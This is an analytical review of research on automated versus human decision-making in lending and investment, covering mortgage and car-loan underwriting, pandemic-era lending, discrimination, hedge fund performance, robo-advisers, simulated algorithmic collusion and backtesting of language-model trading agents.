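Green and Chen defend using lay people by citing research in which financial professionals were even more susceptible than the public to some of the same influences, such as reminders of risk, which made them more cautious. That makes the fall in government aid a more plausible guide to what loan officers would do. It supports the other results less, because the cited research did not test how professionals respond to a credit model.

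A bank would also add pressures that these experiments left out. The paperwork and blame that can follow an override give an underwriter good reason to follow the model more often than the Commission's participants did. Other pressures, such as commissions, work against the model. The car lender's $41 commission was nearly a hundred times what a banker in the experiment could gain by taking the AI's advice.

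## Lending records: performance, overrides and discrimination

Few lenders randomly assign who decides a loan, as the car lender in the trial did, so most evidence on automated lending comes from ordinary loan records. These records cover far more loans than the trial and include the pandemic, but they are harder to interpret because lenders decide which applications go to software and never learn how refused applicants would have repaid.

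### Mortgage systems of the 1990s

American mortgage lenders sell many of their loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that set standards for the loans they buy. In the 1990s Fannie Mae gave lenders Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac gave them Loan Prospector, programs that compare an application with those standards. According to *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025), the result is either "accept", which means that the loan is eligible for purchase, or "caution", which means that an underwriter has to review it by hand. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, has a similar scorecard that returns "accept" or "refer".

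These systems can determine that a loan is eligible but cannot refuse one, so in principle applicants are protected because a person must review the file before the lender turns them down. That protection depends on the lender paying for the review. A lender that rejects every "caution" file without review to save an underwriter's time is using the software as a directive device for refusals as well.

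In an early comparison, *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) found that Loan Prospector predicted default more accurately than manual underwriters did. This accuracy allowed higher approval rates, especially for underserved applicants. Freddie Mac owned the system and so had an interest in the result. Khoei cites a similar, more recent finding by Gao, Yi and Zhang that automated underwriting extended credit to high-risk borrowers without making default more likely.

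A lender can approve more people without raising its limit on default risk if it can better distinguish safer applicants from riskier ones. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and a group of 1,000 applicants has an average risk of 6 per cent. An underwriter who cannot tell them apart refuses them all. If a model can identify 600 whose average risk is 4 per cent, the lender can approve them and refuse the other 400, whose average risk is 9 per cent.

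### Changing the inputs until the score passes

A bank can bar its loan officers from overriding a score and still leave them a way to change the decision. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied lending decisions based only on hard information, meaning recorded facts such as income and existing debts. The bank paid its loan officers according to how much they lent. Officers could not override a failing score, but they could try to get a passing one by entering the data again.

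Loan officers increasingly re-entered data when an application fell short of the cutoff, and some of these applications then passed. They did the same when the bank changed the cutoff. Re-entering data can be innocent, since an officer may have mistyped a salary or found a missing document. But the loans that took more attempts defaulted more often than others, which would not be expected if officers had only been correcting mistakes. This suggests that officers were choosing entries to get the loans through.

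In a hypothetical case, an applicant earns €2,000 a month and spends €900 on rent and other fixed costs. The software gives her 96 points, but she needs 100 for approval. The officer changes her costs to €700, and the score rises to 101. The system records an approval that followed the rules, so it doesn't count as an override even though the officer made the decision.

The lender in the earlier example, which breaks even when 10 per cent of borrowers default, would lose an average of £90 on each loan with a true risk of 13 per cent. An open override would cost the same, but the bank would have the officer's name and reason on file and could check her record later, whereas altered inputs leave it with neither a name nor a reason. The false entries also damage the next version of the model. If many risky borrowers are recorded with low living costs, the model will underestimate how much low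 costs reduce risk, and applicants who really do live frugally will get worse scores.

A bank can look for this by recording every attempt instead of only the last one, and by checking whether an unusual number of applications pass by a point or two. It can also take income data directly from payroll or bank records, or have someone without a sales target enter the data. None of these measures requires a better model, and any credit model constrains lending decisions only to the extent that the bank controls its inputs.

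Removing staff from data entry has a drawback, because people also catch false information. Khoei describes credit analysts at car lenders who ask for documents when an applicant's stated income is implausibly high for her occupation. An officer paid by volume has little reason to make such checks.

Records can also show which part of the work staff should keep. In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2020) used small-business lending records with all the coded demographic and accounting information the loan officers had, and separated the part of each decision explained by this hard information from the part driven by soft information. A machine learning model substantially outperformed the officers at processing the hard information. This supports the arrangement Dawes favoured, in which people supply facts and a formula weighs them, provided the bank can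 trust the facts they enter.

### Car loans on either side of a credit score

Khoei asks why many American car lenders still employ underwriters if software does the job better. At a typical lender, software approves the clearly good applications, rejects the clearly bad ones and refers the rest to a credit analyst, along with files that have missing or contradictory data. The analyst does not see everything that drove the software's result, so she judges the application mostly from scratch.

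Issuers of securities backed by car loans must report every loan to the Securities and Exchange Commission each month, including whether software or a person underwrote it. Khoei used these reports to study about 4.45 million new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Software underwrote 84 per cent of them. Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software, while Nissan's finance company used people for more than half its loans, and Fifth Third Bank used them for all.

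Software approves the easier cases, so comparing automated loans with the others would be misleading. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of software suddenly rises. FICO scores, the most common credit scores in the United States, run from 300 to 850. At Nissan, the chance that software underwrote a loan jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's finance company, it jumped by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. Any difference in defaults between the near-identical borrowers on either side of these scores may be due to automation.

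Crossing a threshold switches only some of the loans to software underwriting, so the method scales up the measured difference in outcomes. Suppose software underwrites 30 of every 100 loans just below a threshold and 38 of every 100 just above it, and the loans above have one more default per 100 than expected. Attributing that extra default to the eight loans that switched gives an estimate that automation raised their default rate by 12.5 percentage points. This scaling turns small differences into large estimates and magnifies any measurement error by the same factor.

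Khoei applied this to 179,968 loans from the two lenders, all within 20 points of a threshold, and compared the effect of automation before and after the pandemic began. Before it, automated and human underwriting had no detectable difference in defaults. Afterwards, automated loans did worse relative to the others:

| Time since the loan was made | Relative increase in automated loans' default rate | Approximate 95% range | Average default rate in the sample |
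|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | −0.7 to 7.9 | 0.3% |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.4 to 16.8 | 1.4% |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.5 to 26.1 | 2.7% |

The ranges follow from the test statistics that Khoei reports. They are wide, and the 12-month range includes zero.

### How far to trust the pandemic estimates

The estimates cannot describe automated loans as a whole. Khoei's averages imply that about 0.6 per cent of the loans made after the pandemic began defaulted within 24 months, down from about 2.1 per cent of those made before. Software underwrote roughly 40 per cent of the later loans. Even if all the defaults had been on these automated loans, their default rate would have been at most about 2 per cent, so automation cannot have raised it by 9.1 points. The 9.1-point estimate can apply only to the few loans that switched to software at a threshold, and it looks very high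 even for them.

The general fall in defaults suggests another explanation. Before the pandemic, 2.5 per cent of loans just below the thresholds defaulted within 24 months, compared with 1.8 per cent just above. Once defaults had fallen to 0.6 per cent overall, that 0.7-point gap could hardly have lasted, even if software and underwriters were as good as before. Khoei's equation accounts for the link between credit scores and defaults but assumes it was the same in both periods, so a narrowing gap could show up as a failure of automation. The 9.1-point estimate rests on a change of only about half a point between the two sides of the thresholds, and the narrowing could account for much of it.

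Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with lenders that used both methods, a comparison that includes borrowers with low credit scores. Relative to the mixed lenders, the share of loans defaulting within 12 months rose by 1.2 points at the fully automated lenders, and the share defaulting within 36 months rose by 2.6 points. The same problem applies here, because the automated lenders had almost no room to improve. Only 0.4 per cent of their pre-pandemic loans defaulted within a year, compared with 2.5 per cent at the mixed lenders, and the rate for the whole sample fell to about 0.5 per cent afterwards. The automated lenders could therefore fall behind the mixed lenders in relative terms without making worse loans than before. Khoei's controls for credit score and income in each period reduce this problem but may not remove it.

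The July 2025 draft of *When Models Fail* reached the same main conclusion as the September version, but its details were quite different. Its sample near the thresholds had 13,924 loans and ended in September 2020. Automated loans did better than human ones before the pandemic, but their relative default rate at 36 months then worsened by 6.3 points, which left it 1.8 points higher than that of human ones. The September version finds a deterioration more than twice as large and no advantage before the pandemic.

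The two versions also differ on what underwriters did. The July draft reports no significant change in loan terms. In the September version, loans underwritten by people became smaller relative to automated ones, in dollars and as a share of the car's value. Khoei infers that underwriters recognised when payment relief had inflated credit scores, and that they anticipated layoffs in exposed industries. That is plausible, but the records show each loan's terms, not the underwriter's reasons. The size of the estimate also calls for caution, because it implies that automated loans became about 69 per cent larger relative to those underwritten by people.

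Both versions are unpublished drafts, and the September one is a job market paper, which a doctoral student circulates when applying for academic posts. Its estimates near the thresholds cover two carmakers' finance companies and borrowers with fairly good credit. These estimates are useful evidence that software's advantage may disappear in a crisis, but they are too fragile to show how large the reversal was.

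If the reversal is real, it would have been costliest among borrowers with low credit scores, the group for which the software had its greatest lead in the randomised trial. Khoei finds that the relative rise in defaults at fully automated lenders was concentrated among borrowers with lower scores, and that these lenders charged them higher rates.

In a conference poster, Khoei (2026) describes human underwriters as a safeguard against model risk, but reports that lenders moved only 2.6 per cent of their lending from software to people after the pandemic began, because existing underwriters were already busy and new ones take a long time to train. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to turn to. A lender that wants this safeguard therefore has to employ more underwriters, and keep them in practice, even when software could do the work more cheaply.

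Khoei attributes the slow response of automated systems partly to the wait for the repayment data needed to retrain a model. But a manager can lower the maximum loan-to-value ratio for every applicant without retraining the model. If automated lenders went on making large loans to people in collapsing industries, the model was partly at fault, but so were the people who set the lenders' limits.

### Online lenders in March 2020

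Some online lenders stopped lending altogether in response to the pandemic. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2021), in *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, studied a platform that passes small businesses' applications to dozens of online lenders. The platform handled an estimated 10 per cent of online small-business lending in the United States. These lenders rely on recorded data, such as credit scores and bank statements, and seldom take collateral.

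The lenders received more than twice as many applications in March 2020 as a year earlier. The applicants' average credit score was 671, up from 652, and their bank balances were 47 per cent higher. Yet over the month the chance that an applicant with given characteristics would receive an offer fell from 48.2 to 14.4 per cent. By the last week, the number of loans was 80 per cent below its February level. The lenders answered applications at least as quickly as before, so staff were not overwhelmed.

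The better-looking applicants show how the data had become a poor guide to risk. A restaurant's bank statements for December to February did not reflect the coming lockdown. Lenders could have responded to the new risk by charging more or by favouring industries that could operate during a lockdown, but they did little of either. Usually, a lender kept lending at its February level and then abruptly almost stopped.

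Ben-David and his colleagues have explained this in two ways. In the 2022 revision of the working paper, they mainly attribute it to lenders losing funding. Online lenders have no deposits, so they finance loans with credit lines and by selling loans to investors, and they can lose both sources when existing borrowers start missing payments. The lenders with the riskiest borrowers tended to stop lending first. The most persuasive test compares different lenders' responses to the same application. Cautious lenders kept making offers to businesses that more risk-tolerant lenders turned down, the opposite of what we would expect if applicants had simply become too risky.

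The published version, *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025), emphasises the models. In this account, lenders kept using their existing models until they recognised that the models had become inadequate, and then stopped lending. In an abstract of the paper, Ben-David and colleagues say only that the risk of miscalibrated models was the "likely" reason. The sudden stops fit either explanation, since a lender could stop lending suddenly because it had run out of money or because it had lost faith in its model. The comparison of offers on the same application favours a shortage of money as the explanation, though a lender with riskier borrowers may also have had more reason to doubt its model.

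In either case, people still had authority over the machine, but at these lenders they used that authority mostly to stop lending. This protected the lenders from bad loans but also cut off businesses that would have repaid. A bank whose underwriters know its customers can decide case by case, if it has the money to lend.

### Italian banks that score borrowers with AI

Italian loan records from the same period include lenders that used AI and also had deposits. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) combines these records, for 2019 and 2020, with a survey in which banks reported whether they used AI and big data to help evaluate borrowers. Of 124 banks, nine did so at the start of 2019, and another five began during the period. The survey does not distinguish AI that makes lending decisions from AI that advises loan officers.

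The researchers compared loans to the same firm from different banks in the same quarter, so that differences in the need for credit would not distort the result. They used the length of a firm's relationship with a bank to measure how much soft information the bank had. This measure is imperfect because a long relationship can also mean that the firm cannot borrow elsewhere.

At banks without AI, long relationships worked like insurance. In 2019, the longer a firm had been a customer, the more slowly its credit grew and the higher its interest rate. In 2020 the pattern reversed, and long-standing customers got more credit at lower rates. The pandemic raised the effect of a longer relationship on a loan's quarterly growth by 1.36 percentage points and lowered its effect on the interest rate by 0.09 points. Both figures are per unit of the logarithm of the relationship's length, which corresponds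 to a relationship about 2.7 times as long.

At banks with AI, the effect of the length of the relationship did not differ significantly between 2019 and 2020. Long-standing customers got better terms from these banks than from other banks before the pandemic, and similar terms during it. An Italian manufacturer with a long banking relationship would therefore have preferred a bank with AI in 2019, but would have had no clear reason to prefer either kind in 2020.

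The effects extended to firms' investment and employment. During the pandemic, firms with longer lending relationships had more of both, and more credit. Moving from a fairly short to a fairly long relationship raised a firm's stock of term loans by about 5 per cent, but by only about 2 per cent if its main lender used AI and supplied half its credit. The corresponding differences in investment and employment were much smaller.

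Unlike the American online lenders, these banks kept lending, which is a reason to doubt that data-driven scoring alone caused the American collapse. But Italian banks also had government guarantees on many loans and staff who knew their customers. The study measures how much banks lent and at what price, not whether borrowers repaid. It also leaves out firms with only one bank, which probably depend most on that bank's knowledge of them. So it can't show whether protecting long-standing customers was good judgement or lost the banks money.

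### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

Automation can remove unequal treatment, the kind of discrimination in which staff judge two applicants with the same file differently because of their race or sex. Another kind, unequal outcomes, can remain because the same rule can refuse more people from one group if their recorded incomes, debts or credit scores differ from those of other groups.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, and its rule approves 800 of the white applicants and 600 of the Black ones. Another 100 in each group narrowly miss the cutoff, and officers may make exceptions for them. The officers approve 50 of these white applicants and 25 of the Black ones, although the two groups' files are equally strong. The overall approval rates are then 85 per cent for white applicants and 62.5 per cent for Black applicants. Without the officers' discretion, the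 gap would fall from 22.5 to 20 percentage points. The remaining 20 points come from the rule and the data, and could arise even if nobody at the bank were prejudiced.

Those 20 points may or may not be fair. They may reflect real differences in the ability to repay, which may result from past discrimination. They may also come from bad measurement. For example, a credit file that leaves out rent payments understates the reliability of people who have always rented.

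*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that automation can help Black-owned businesses get loans. The paper examines the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave American small businesses government-backed loans during the pandemic. Black-owned businesses got these loans disproportionately from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, their lending to Black-owned businesses increased.

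The increase at individual banks matters because it is harder to explain by differences between the customers of banks and online lenders. But prejudice is not the only possible explanation. Automation makes small loans cheaper to process and lets a bank serve businesses far from its branches, and both would help Black-owned firms if they tended to seek smaller loans or were further away. The lenders also faced no credit risk on these loans. Howell and her colleagues therefore tested what happens when software takes over processing from staff, not whether a model that predicts default treats Black applicants fairly.

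For ordinary mortgages, staff seem to add less to the gap. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used records that include applicants' credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems such as Desktop Underwriter. These systems do not use race, but minority applicants were still less likely to get an automated approval because, on average, they had lower credit scores and borrowed more relative to their means.

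Recorded risk factors explained most of the difference in refusals, leaving a gap of about 1 to 2 percentage points. The researchers found that risk factors missing from their data explained at least some of that gap. The result limits how much unequal treatment by staff could have contributed, but it does not show that the credit scores were fair. Software already constrains staff heavily in this market, and loan officers with more freedom might discriminate more, as the results from the Paycheck Protection Program suggest. Application records also leave out people whom a lender discouraged from applying.

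Language models can reintroduce unequal treatment into the software itself. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave language models real mortgage application data and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants whose applications were otherwise identical. The gaps were largest at low credit scores.

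Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. That is encouraging, but it also means one sentence in the instructions can change who gets a mortgage. A lender would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its instructions or model, and developers have replaced the models of 2024 several times since. Leaving race out of the file would be an obvious precaution, but names, addresses and language can still reveal it.

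If a gap between groups arises because staff treat applicants unequally, removing their discretion can help. A directive device won't fix a gap that comes from the data or the rule, because it applies the same rule to every applicant. The lender then has to change the data, the model or the cutoff. Outsiders who see only a few surprising decisions usually can't tell which cause is at work, a difficulty that also arose in the Apple Card inquiry.

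### The missing record of refused applicants

Almost all these comparisons rely on approved loans, which can make a strict lender look like a good judge. Suppose software approves 500 of 1,000 applicants and 20 of them default, a rate of 4 per cent. Underwriters judging the same applicants approve those 500 and another 200, and 42 of the 700 default, a rate of 6 per cent.

The software has the lower default rate, but the lender's profit depends on the extra 200 loans, of which 22 (11 per cent) defaulted. A lender that breaks even at a 10 per cent default rate loses a little on these loans, while one that breaks even at 15 per cent gives up a profit by using the software. Neither default rate shows whether the 300 applicants whom both refused would have repaid.

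Tests for discrimination have the same weakness. If a lender held Black applicants to a higher standard, those it only just approved would default less often than white borrowers in the same position. Records usually give the average default rate for everyone approved, which can be misleading. For example, a lender might refuse everyone with a default risk above 10 per cent. Approved white borrowers might average 3 per cent and approved Black borrowers 6 per cent, because more of the Black borrowers are near the limit. The averages would seem to show that the lender favours Black applicants, although it applies the same limit to everyone.

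A model trained on approved loans can also keep its mistakes indefinitely. If it wrongly refuses everybody with a gap in employment, nobody with such a gap appears in next year's repayment data, so the data used to retrain it contains no evidence of the mistake. The lender might check whether the people it refused repaid loans from other lenders, but this covers only those who got such loans, possibly on different terms.

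Approving some refused applicants at random is the most reliable solution, but it costs money. The lender in the earlier example loses an average of £60 on each loan to applicants with a 12 per cent risk. Lending to 500 of them would cost about £30,000, and the estimated default rate could still vary by chance from about 9 to 15 per cent. That range includes the lender's break-even point of 10 per cent, so the lender might need several thousand loans to be confident that the refusals were right.

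Human underwriters produce some of this information unintentionally, because some are more lenient than others. If a bank assigns files to them at random, the extra loans made by the lenient ones show how applicants refused by stricter colleagues would have repaid. A binding cutoff removes that variation by applying the same standard to everyone, so a lender that automates its refusals has to plan and pay for experiments to find out which refusals were mistakes.

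## Trading and investment records: rules, discretion and AI agents

Investment firms could measure the value of human overrides much more easily than banks can, because a fund can look up what happened to a share it decided not to buy, while a lender rarely learns how a refused applicant would have repaid. Most published research instead compares whole funds. It finds no clear overall winner between hedge funds that follow a computer's rules and those that rely on managers' judgement.

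### Who decides a trade

When a manager decides to sell 500,000 shares and leaves the routing of the order to an execution algorithm, the algorithm is directive only for the size, timing and destination of each piece.

In a systematic fund, a model chooses the trades. Staff maintain the model, set limits on its positions and sometimes send the orders by hand. The model is a directive device if they have to follow it. In a discretionary fund, managers choose the trades themselves. They may start from a list of shares screened by software, which then serves as decision support.

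High-frequency trading firms use software that places and cancels orders faster than a person can read them, so each order is a fully automated decision. Staff can control the strategy as a whole by rewriting the code, capping losses or switching the system off, but they can't reconsider an individual order before it goes out.

A fund's label does not reliably show how much its staff intervene. *Bridging the Fundamental–Quant Divide* (2022), a CFA Institute blog post, reports that few quantitative strategies run entirely by computer from day to day, because people often override or update the model. It adds that these firms test their models' decisions thoroughly but seldom test those made by their staff. Its author works for a company that analyses fund managers' decisions, and so has an interest in finding this gap, but a fund could easily check for it.

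Suppose a model's buy orders earn an average of 0.5 per cent after costs, and a manager cancels 40 that would each have earned 0.2 per cent. She has correctly spotted weak trades, but each cancellation still loses 0.2 per cent if the money sits idle. If the fund can put the money into more of the model's other trades, each cancellation gains 0.3 percentage points. The fund can calculate both figures from its log, but for large orders it must also estimate how much its buying would have moved the price.

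### Systematic and discretionary hedge funds

The best-known comparison, *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017), covers more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. The researchers classified a fund as systematic if its description contained any of six words or word fragments, such as "algorithm", "model" or "system", and as discretionary if it didn't. The funds were either equity funds, which mainly trade shares, or macro funds, which bet on broad movements in markets such as bonds and currencies.

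Their main measure was alpha, the return left after subtracting what a fund earned from well-known sources, such as the stock market. They estimated it with the equation *R* = α + β₁*F*₁ + β₂*F*₂ + … + ε. Here *R* is the fund group's return above the short-term interest rate, each *F* is the return on one source, each β is the group's exposure to that source, and ε is the unexplained variation.

Systematic macro funds earned an average of 5.01 per cent a year, which the adjustment reduces to an alpha of 4.85 per cent. The adjustment subtracts 2.01 percentage points for exposure to bonds and 1.36 for exposure to shares, credit and several simple trading strategies. It then adds back the 3.21 points the funds lost by behaving partly as if they had bought insurance against large market swings.

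| Funds | Average return | Alpha | Volatility of adjusted returns | Alpha divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

All these returns are after fees. The 3.28-point gap between the macro alphas had a t-statistic of 1.66, below the value of about 2 that researchers usually require before ruling out chance. Systematic macro funds' returns also varied about twice as much as those of discretionary macro funds. The equity gap was close to zero.

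The macro result also depends on which sources of return the researchers subtracted. Adding back the insurance cost accounts for about 1.9 points of the gap. The researchers did not subtract returns from trend following (buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling) because it became widely known only after 1996. Many systematic macro funds follow trends, so some of their alpha may be a return that investors can now get from a simple rule. That would still be evidence for using rules, but not for using complicated ones.

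Choosing the right fund mattered more than choosing the right category. Within each of the four groups, a fund at the 75th percentile earned between 5.5 and 7.7 percentage points a year more than one at the 25th. All four researchers had worked for or advised Man Group, which runs systematic funds. Even so, they concluded that such funds are not inherently better, though investors' distrust of them may be unjustified.

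In *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models*, Chuang and Kuan (2025) repeated the comparison on 5,034 funds with data from 1994 to 2015. They trained a language model to recognise systematic funds from their descriptions, and it classified 93 per cent of a held-out set of macro funds correctly. Systematic funds had higher average alphas in most comparisons, but discretionary funds that looked for undervalued shares did better under all five risk adjustments. The units of the alphas are unclear, so the direction of the differences is more useful than their size.

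Chuang and Kuan also counted the funds whose alpha was too high to put down to luck, after allowing for the number of funds they tested. Among macro funds, 15.4 per cent of discretionary funds passed this test, compared with 10.0 per cent of systematic funds, in the version with seven risk factors. Among equity funds, 24.6 per cent of systematic funds passed, compared with 22.8 per cent of discretionary funds. Systematic macro funds can have the higher average and still pass less often because large swings in returns make skill harder to tell from luck.

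Both studies classify funds by the funds' own descriptions. A fund that advertises a model counts as systematic even if its manager overrides the model every week. This would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are. The results therefore compare two styles of investing, and forbidding overrides within a fund could have quite a different effect.

### Recessions and newer evidence

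According to CFA Institute, Simona Abis found that American quantitative equity mutual funds did better than discretionary ones outside recessions and worse during them between 2000 and 2017. The United States had only two recessions in those years, both unusual, so the recession result rests on limited evidence. That result is consistent with the car loan records, in which automated underwriting did less well relative to human underwriting after the pandemic began.

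The data company Preqin reported a similar result for managed futures funds, or CTAs, which trade contracts on commodities, currencies and other assets. In *Discretionary CTAs are outperforming their systematic counterparts*, Preqin wrote that systematic funds were struggling to adjust to the pandemic economy and that discretionary funds had done better before. Harvey and colleagues found that systematic macro funds did better on average, but they studied an earlier period and a different set of funds.

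*Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (Hu, Rohrer and Zhang, 2025) looks at trades instead of labels. It measures how closely American equity mutual funds' trading followed signals from a neural network that used both numbers and text. Funds that followed the signals more closely performed better, and the researchers attribute part of the lasting benefit to managers' ability to combine machine learning with their own expertise. But the signals came from the researchers' own network, and a manager could have reached the same trades through ordinary analysis, so the measure shows how far a fund's trades agreed with a machine, not whether the fund used one.

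Discretionary managers' trades can be fairly predictable. Cohen, Lu and Nguyen separate the predictable part of managers' behaviour from their novel responses to events. investingLive's *Bloomberg* (2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same study, AI predicted the direction of 71 per cent of active funds' trades, but not their size. Larger and more expensive funds were less predictable, while managers with long tenure or several products were more predictable.

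That percentage should be compared with a baseline. If 65 per cent of a growing fund's trades are purchases, always guessing "buy" is right 65 per cent of the time. Predicting a manager's trades is also different from predicting the market, because a program that copies her perfectly will copy her bad trades too. Before automating its routine trades, a fund would need to know whether the unpredictable ones earn enough to justify leaving them to her discretion.

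### An automated adviser for private investors

Private investors often make mistakes that simple software can correct, such as holding shares in too few companies. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied a tool that built a portfolio for each investor from her holdings and preferences. Clients appear to have been free to accept or decline its trades, which would make it decision support. A robo-adviser that trades a client's account without the client's approval is a directive device.

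Investors with poorly diversified portfolios gained most. They bought more stocks, their portfolios became less volatile and their returns improved. A research summary by CFA Institute (2019) sets the threshold at 10 stocks, while an earlier conference abstract, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (2018), reports the gains for people who had held fewer than five. Investors who had held more than 10 stocks ended up with fewer, and their diversification barely changed.

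Arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose each share has an annual volatility of 30 per cent from events at its own company, and these events are unrelated. An equal investment in *n* shares then has a company-specific volatility of 30/√*n* per cent. Software that adds shares to a portfolio therefore reduces this volatility less for investors who already hold many. Moving from 4 shares to 9 reduces it from 15 to 10 per cent, while moving from 16 to 25 reduces it only from 7.5 to 6.

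In their 2018 working paper, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi also found that the tool reduced, but did not eliminate, several common biases for all investors, including the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. If clients could decline trades, some of the remaining bias may have come from their choices about which advice to follow. Clients who adopted the tool already had more money, traded more and earned better risk-adjusted returns than those who didn't, so a simple comparison of the two groups would exaggerate its benefits.

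### When many models sell at once

A good override at one firm cannot correct a problem caused by many firms trading alike. Suppose ten funds use similar models, and each holds a million shares in a company whose shares normally trade at two million a day. One fund selling 200,000 shares a day, a tenth of the normal volume, can sell its whole holding in five days. If all ten models signal a sale together, the funds will be trying to sell ten million shares, which is five days of normal trading for the whole market. A manager who overrides her model and keeps her shares is still hurt by the fall in price that the other nine funds cause, and if she sells, she adds to the fall.

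Acadian's *Misplaced Anxiety* uses "crowding" to mean that positions in similar strategies have grown so large relative to available liquidity that forced selling by some funds could cause severe losses at the rest. Acadian, an asset manager with a commercial interest in systematic investing, argues that the label "quant" is a poor guide to this risk. A systematic fund that looks for cheap shares may have more holdings in common with a discretionary fund that does the same than with a systematic fund that follows trends. Supervisors would therefore learn more from comparing funds' positions than from counting how many funds use models. The 2010 flash crash shows how quickly automated selling can trigger more selling.

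Language models could make firms more alike in a new way if many firms rely on a few suppliers to interpret the same news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* uses a stylised model to link this danger to how varied the agents are, how directly their decisions lead to orders, and how concentrated their suppliers are. Its small empirical test measures how share prices reacted to announcements about AI agents' abilities, so it does not show that shared models have destabilised any market.

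### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Trading algorithms might also reduce competition without anyone programming them to. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with several traders who know something about an asset's value, a market maker who sets prices, and other investors, some of whom trade at random. If the informed traders all buy heavily, the price quickly rises to the asset's value and little profit remains, so as a group they do better by buying less.

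Each informed trader was a learning algorithm that estimated how profitable each order size was in each situation. Usually it chose the size with the highest estimate, and occasionally it tried another. After each round it updated the estimate by a rule of this form:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (profit + *d* × best estimate for the next situation)

Here *a* sets how quickly the algorithm learns, and *d* sets how much weight it gives to future profits. The algorithms exchanged no messages and had no instruction to cooperate, but they earned more than they would have in competition.

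Dou and colleagues identified two ways this could happen, one of which is retaliation. In an invented example, two traders earn 10 each if both buy modestly and 6 each if both buy heavily. If only one buys heavily, that trader earns 13 and the other earns 4. Buying heavily is therefore more profitable in a single round. But if each algorithm has learned to respond to an unexpected jump in price by buying heavily for the next two rounds, a trader that buys heavily first gains 3 once and then loses 4 in each of those rounds. Retaliation works only when traders can infer from prices what their rivals have done, so heavy random trading can prevent it.

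The other route is a shared learning error. When a large order loses heavily through bad luck, the algorithm lowers its estimated profit for orders of that size. It then seldom places them again, so the estimate stays too low. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because the algorithm repeats an order that did well and soon corrects an estimate that is too high. Algorithms that learn this way all drift towards smaller orders, without any threat of retaliation.

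A person checking one modest order would see nothing wrong, and a compliance officer searching for messages between firms would find none. But the simulation does not show how often this happens in real markets. The simulated traders learned by similar methods, over a very large number of rounds, in a market with fixed rules. Real firms use different methods, change them often and limit how much money an algorithm may lose by experimenting. New competitors can also enter when profits are high. To detect the effect in live trading, researchers would need to know what profits firms would have earned under competition, which they can't observe directly.

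### Agents that interpret news and plan

With a fixed trading rule, people decide in advance what information counts. A fund might buy a share whenever reported earnings exceed forecasts by 5 per cent, and anyone with the figures can work out what the rule will do. An AI agent built on a language model might instead read the whole earnings report, find that the profit came from selling a building, look up the company's debts and decide not to buy. The agent may avoid a mistake that the rule would have caused, but the fund has handed it the choice of which information to use and how to weigh it.

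*AI Agents in Financial Markets* divides an agent system into four layers: gathering data, reasoning, forming a strategy, and executing it under controls. One design it cites, TradingAgents, assigns the roles of analyst, trader and risk manager to separate agents, as in an investment firm. But if the risk and trading agents run on the same underlying model, they may miss the same errors. A fixed limit on position size avoids this problem because it applies no matter how persuasive the trading agent's argument is.

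A manager can ask an agent to explain its plan before it trades, which she could not do with a high-frequency program, but the explanation helps only if she has time to check it. According to the paper, agents will probably have bounded autonomy in the near term, working as supervised assistants, monitors and constrained execution tools, while more autonomous trading is only now moving from prototypes to early deployment.

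### Backtests and live results

Most claims about a trading model's skill start with a backtest, which applies the model to past data and calculates what it would have earned. Even an ordinary backtest can mislead, because a researcher who tries 200 worthless rules will find about five that look statistically convincing by chance, and she may report only the best.

Language models add another problem, because they may have learned about the period used for the test. Suppose a model was trained on text up to the end of 2025, and a researcher gives it news from March 2023 and asks which shares to buy. The training text may include later articles about which companies collapsed and which prospered. The model can then pick winners from memory while its explanation refers only to the March news.

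Telling the model to ignore later events does not remove what it has learned about them. Hiding company names helps, but a distinctive product or lawsuit can still identify the company. An agent with a search tool can also retrieve articles written after the test date. A researcher can reduce these risks by testing only on events after the model's training data ends and by restricting the agent to documents that existed at the time. Trading in real time is safer still, as long as the researcher does not change the system once the test begins.

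Some real-time tests use simulated trades at live prices. The agent has no access to later prices, but these tests leave out the effect of its orders on the price, which only trading with real money includes. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* cites a 2025 benchmark, *When Agents Trade*, that tests language-model agents trading shares and cryptocurrencies in real time.

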